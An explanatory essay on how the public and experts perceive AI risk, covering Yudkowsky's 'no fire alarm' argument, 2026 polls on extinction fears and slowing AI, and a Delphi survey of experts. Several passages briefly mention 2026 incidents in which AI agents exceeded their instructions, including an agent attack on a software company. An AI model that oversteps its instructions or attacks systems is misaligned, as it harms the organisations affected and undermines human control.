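Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" opens with a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who each sat with two actors who ignored it.

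Yudkowsky argued that smoke can inform people of a fire, but an alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard, so they can leave the building without looking foolish. He argued that AGI would have no equivalent. However impressive an achievement was, respected people would still disagree about whether it was time to act, and everyone else would keep waiting to see how others reacted. Even people close to the work might not foresee a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew.

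Yudkowsky also complained that people who thought it too early to worry rarely named the achievement that would change their minds. A related habit is to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In experiments published in 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. People may respond to AI's successes by changing what they think sets humans apart.

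Raising the bar for what counts as a sign of general intelligence is sometimes right, as it was when recognising melanomas turned out not to need it. But if a person raises the bar after every AI success, no evidence could change her mind. She can guard against this by writing down in advance which achievements would surprise her and how much they would change her estimate of the risk.

Events in 2026 partly support Yudkowsky's view. The launch of GPT-6 Astra led to a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. In October, President Trump was still describing warnings about AI as a "hoax" while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

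Public opinion fits the essay less well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. More than three-quarters therefore wanted at least a slowdown. But no single achievement brought them to that view, so Yudkowsky's narrower claim may still be right. People can also favour a slower pace because of jobs, data centres or hacking without expecting AGI soon.

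### How many Americans fear extinction?

Polls from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about how many Americans fear extinction. Quinnipiac reported that 73 percent were concerned. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, and 63 percent saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would destroy humanity, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

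Most of the disagreement comes from the wording and from which answers the pollster adds together.

| Poll | What people rated | Most worried answers | With milder answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% at least "moderate" |
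| ABC/Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high | not reported |

The shares of people giving the most worried answers differ by only five percentage points, so a little over a third is a fair summary. Being concerned about a risk is also different from thinking it likely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could reasonably be very concerned about it, while someone who calls the risk "moderate" may have no number in mind. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though some of them may not have meant it literally.

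Wording also affects support for a pause. In the same poll, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely but people wanted it to slow down. Many Americans seem to prefer slowing down when a pollster offers that option, and some choose a pause when the alternative is continuing as before.

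Immediate harms worry more people than extinction does, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The Pulse of NH reports that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent of greater economic inequality. Since a majority chose "high" for each of these dangers, many people must have chosen it for several, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have only a small amount of worry to divide among dangers.

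People also worry more about human misuse than about machines acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so most of the public evidently doesn't see the two goals as competing.

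Finding AI useful does not seem to remove people's doubts about it. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally, so some people must have given both answers. If ordinary users think this way, better products could make AI more popular in daily life without making the long-run danger seem smaller.

In early 2025 AAA, the American motoring association, reported that 13 percent of American drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while 61 percent would be afraid to. Waymo already had a good safety record in several cities by then, but most Americans had never had the chance to take one of its taxis.

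A person might distrust driverless cars because she thinks AI is incompetent, which would be a reason to fear superintelligence less. Or she might distrust all machines that make decisions without people, and fear both. To find out which is more common, pollsters would have to ask the same people about driverless cars and extinction from AI, and compare those who have ridden in a driverless taxi with those who haven't.

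### Did the incidents of 2026 change people's minds?

Worry about AI has risen over several years. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 71 percent of Americans now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026.

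It is much harder to tell whether the incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions added to this. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March, before the incidents, and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53 percent said more harm, little changed from March. But an attack by AI agents on a software company may not change what people expect in their daily lives, so they could have become more afraid of extinction without answering this question differently.

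YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The week before the poll, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace and staff at his company had warned that AI might kill everyone. If concern did jump that month, the warnings might explain it as well as the incidents.

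A longer comparison suggests that political views affect how people respond to the news. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through better chatbots, more driverless taxis and runaway agents. If those events had frightened people regardless of their politics, conservatives' concern should have risen too. Liberals may have followed different news, or trusted the government less to control AI after Trump returned to office.

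To measure the effect of the incidents properly, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after July 2026. The polls above don't include such a pair.

### How experts' fears compare

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and again if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

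The experts estimated that, without extra precautions, dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design had a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimates were 21 percent for deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for concentration of power and 12.8 percent for false information. With practical precautions, the first two estimates fell to about 12 percent each, and the estimate for AI systems pursuing aims that conflict with people's fell by 8 points, to 9 percent.

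These numbers are much less extreme than they look, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost that much money. The top category also has no upper limit, so the study gives no separate probability of extinction. Forecasting tournaments that used a far stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

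The public and the experts were asked different questions, but their concerns overlap. More Americans rated hacking a high risk than any other danger, and more experts placed weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns than any other risk (26.8 percent). Unemployment worries most Americans, and the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. The experts were far from unanimous, though, since no risk appeared in the top three of more than about a quarter of them.

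Even experts' worries do not always match their own estimates of how severe each risk is. People relying too much on AI or using it unsafely ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth in severity. One reason may be that experts rated severity only in areas they knew well, but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may have stood out more. If so, the news would influence experts' worries as it does other readers'.
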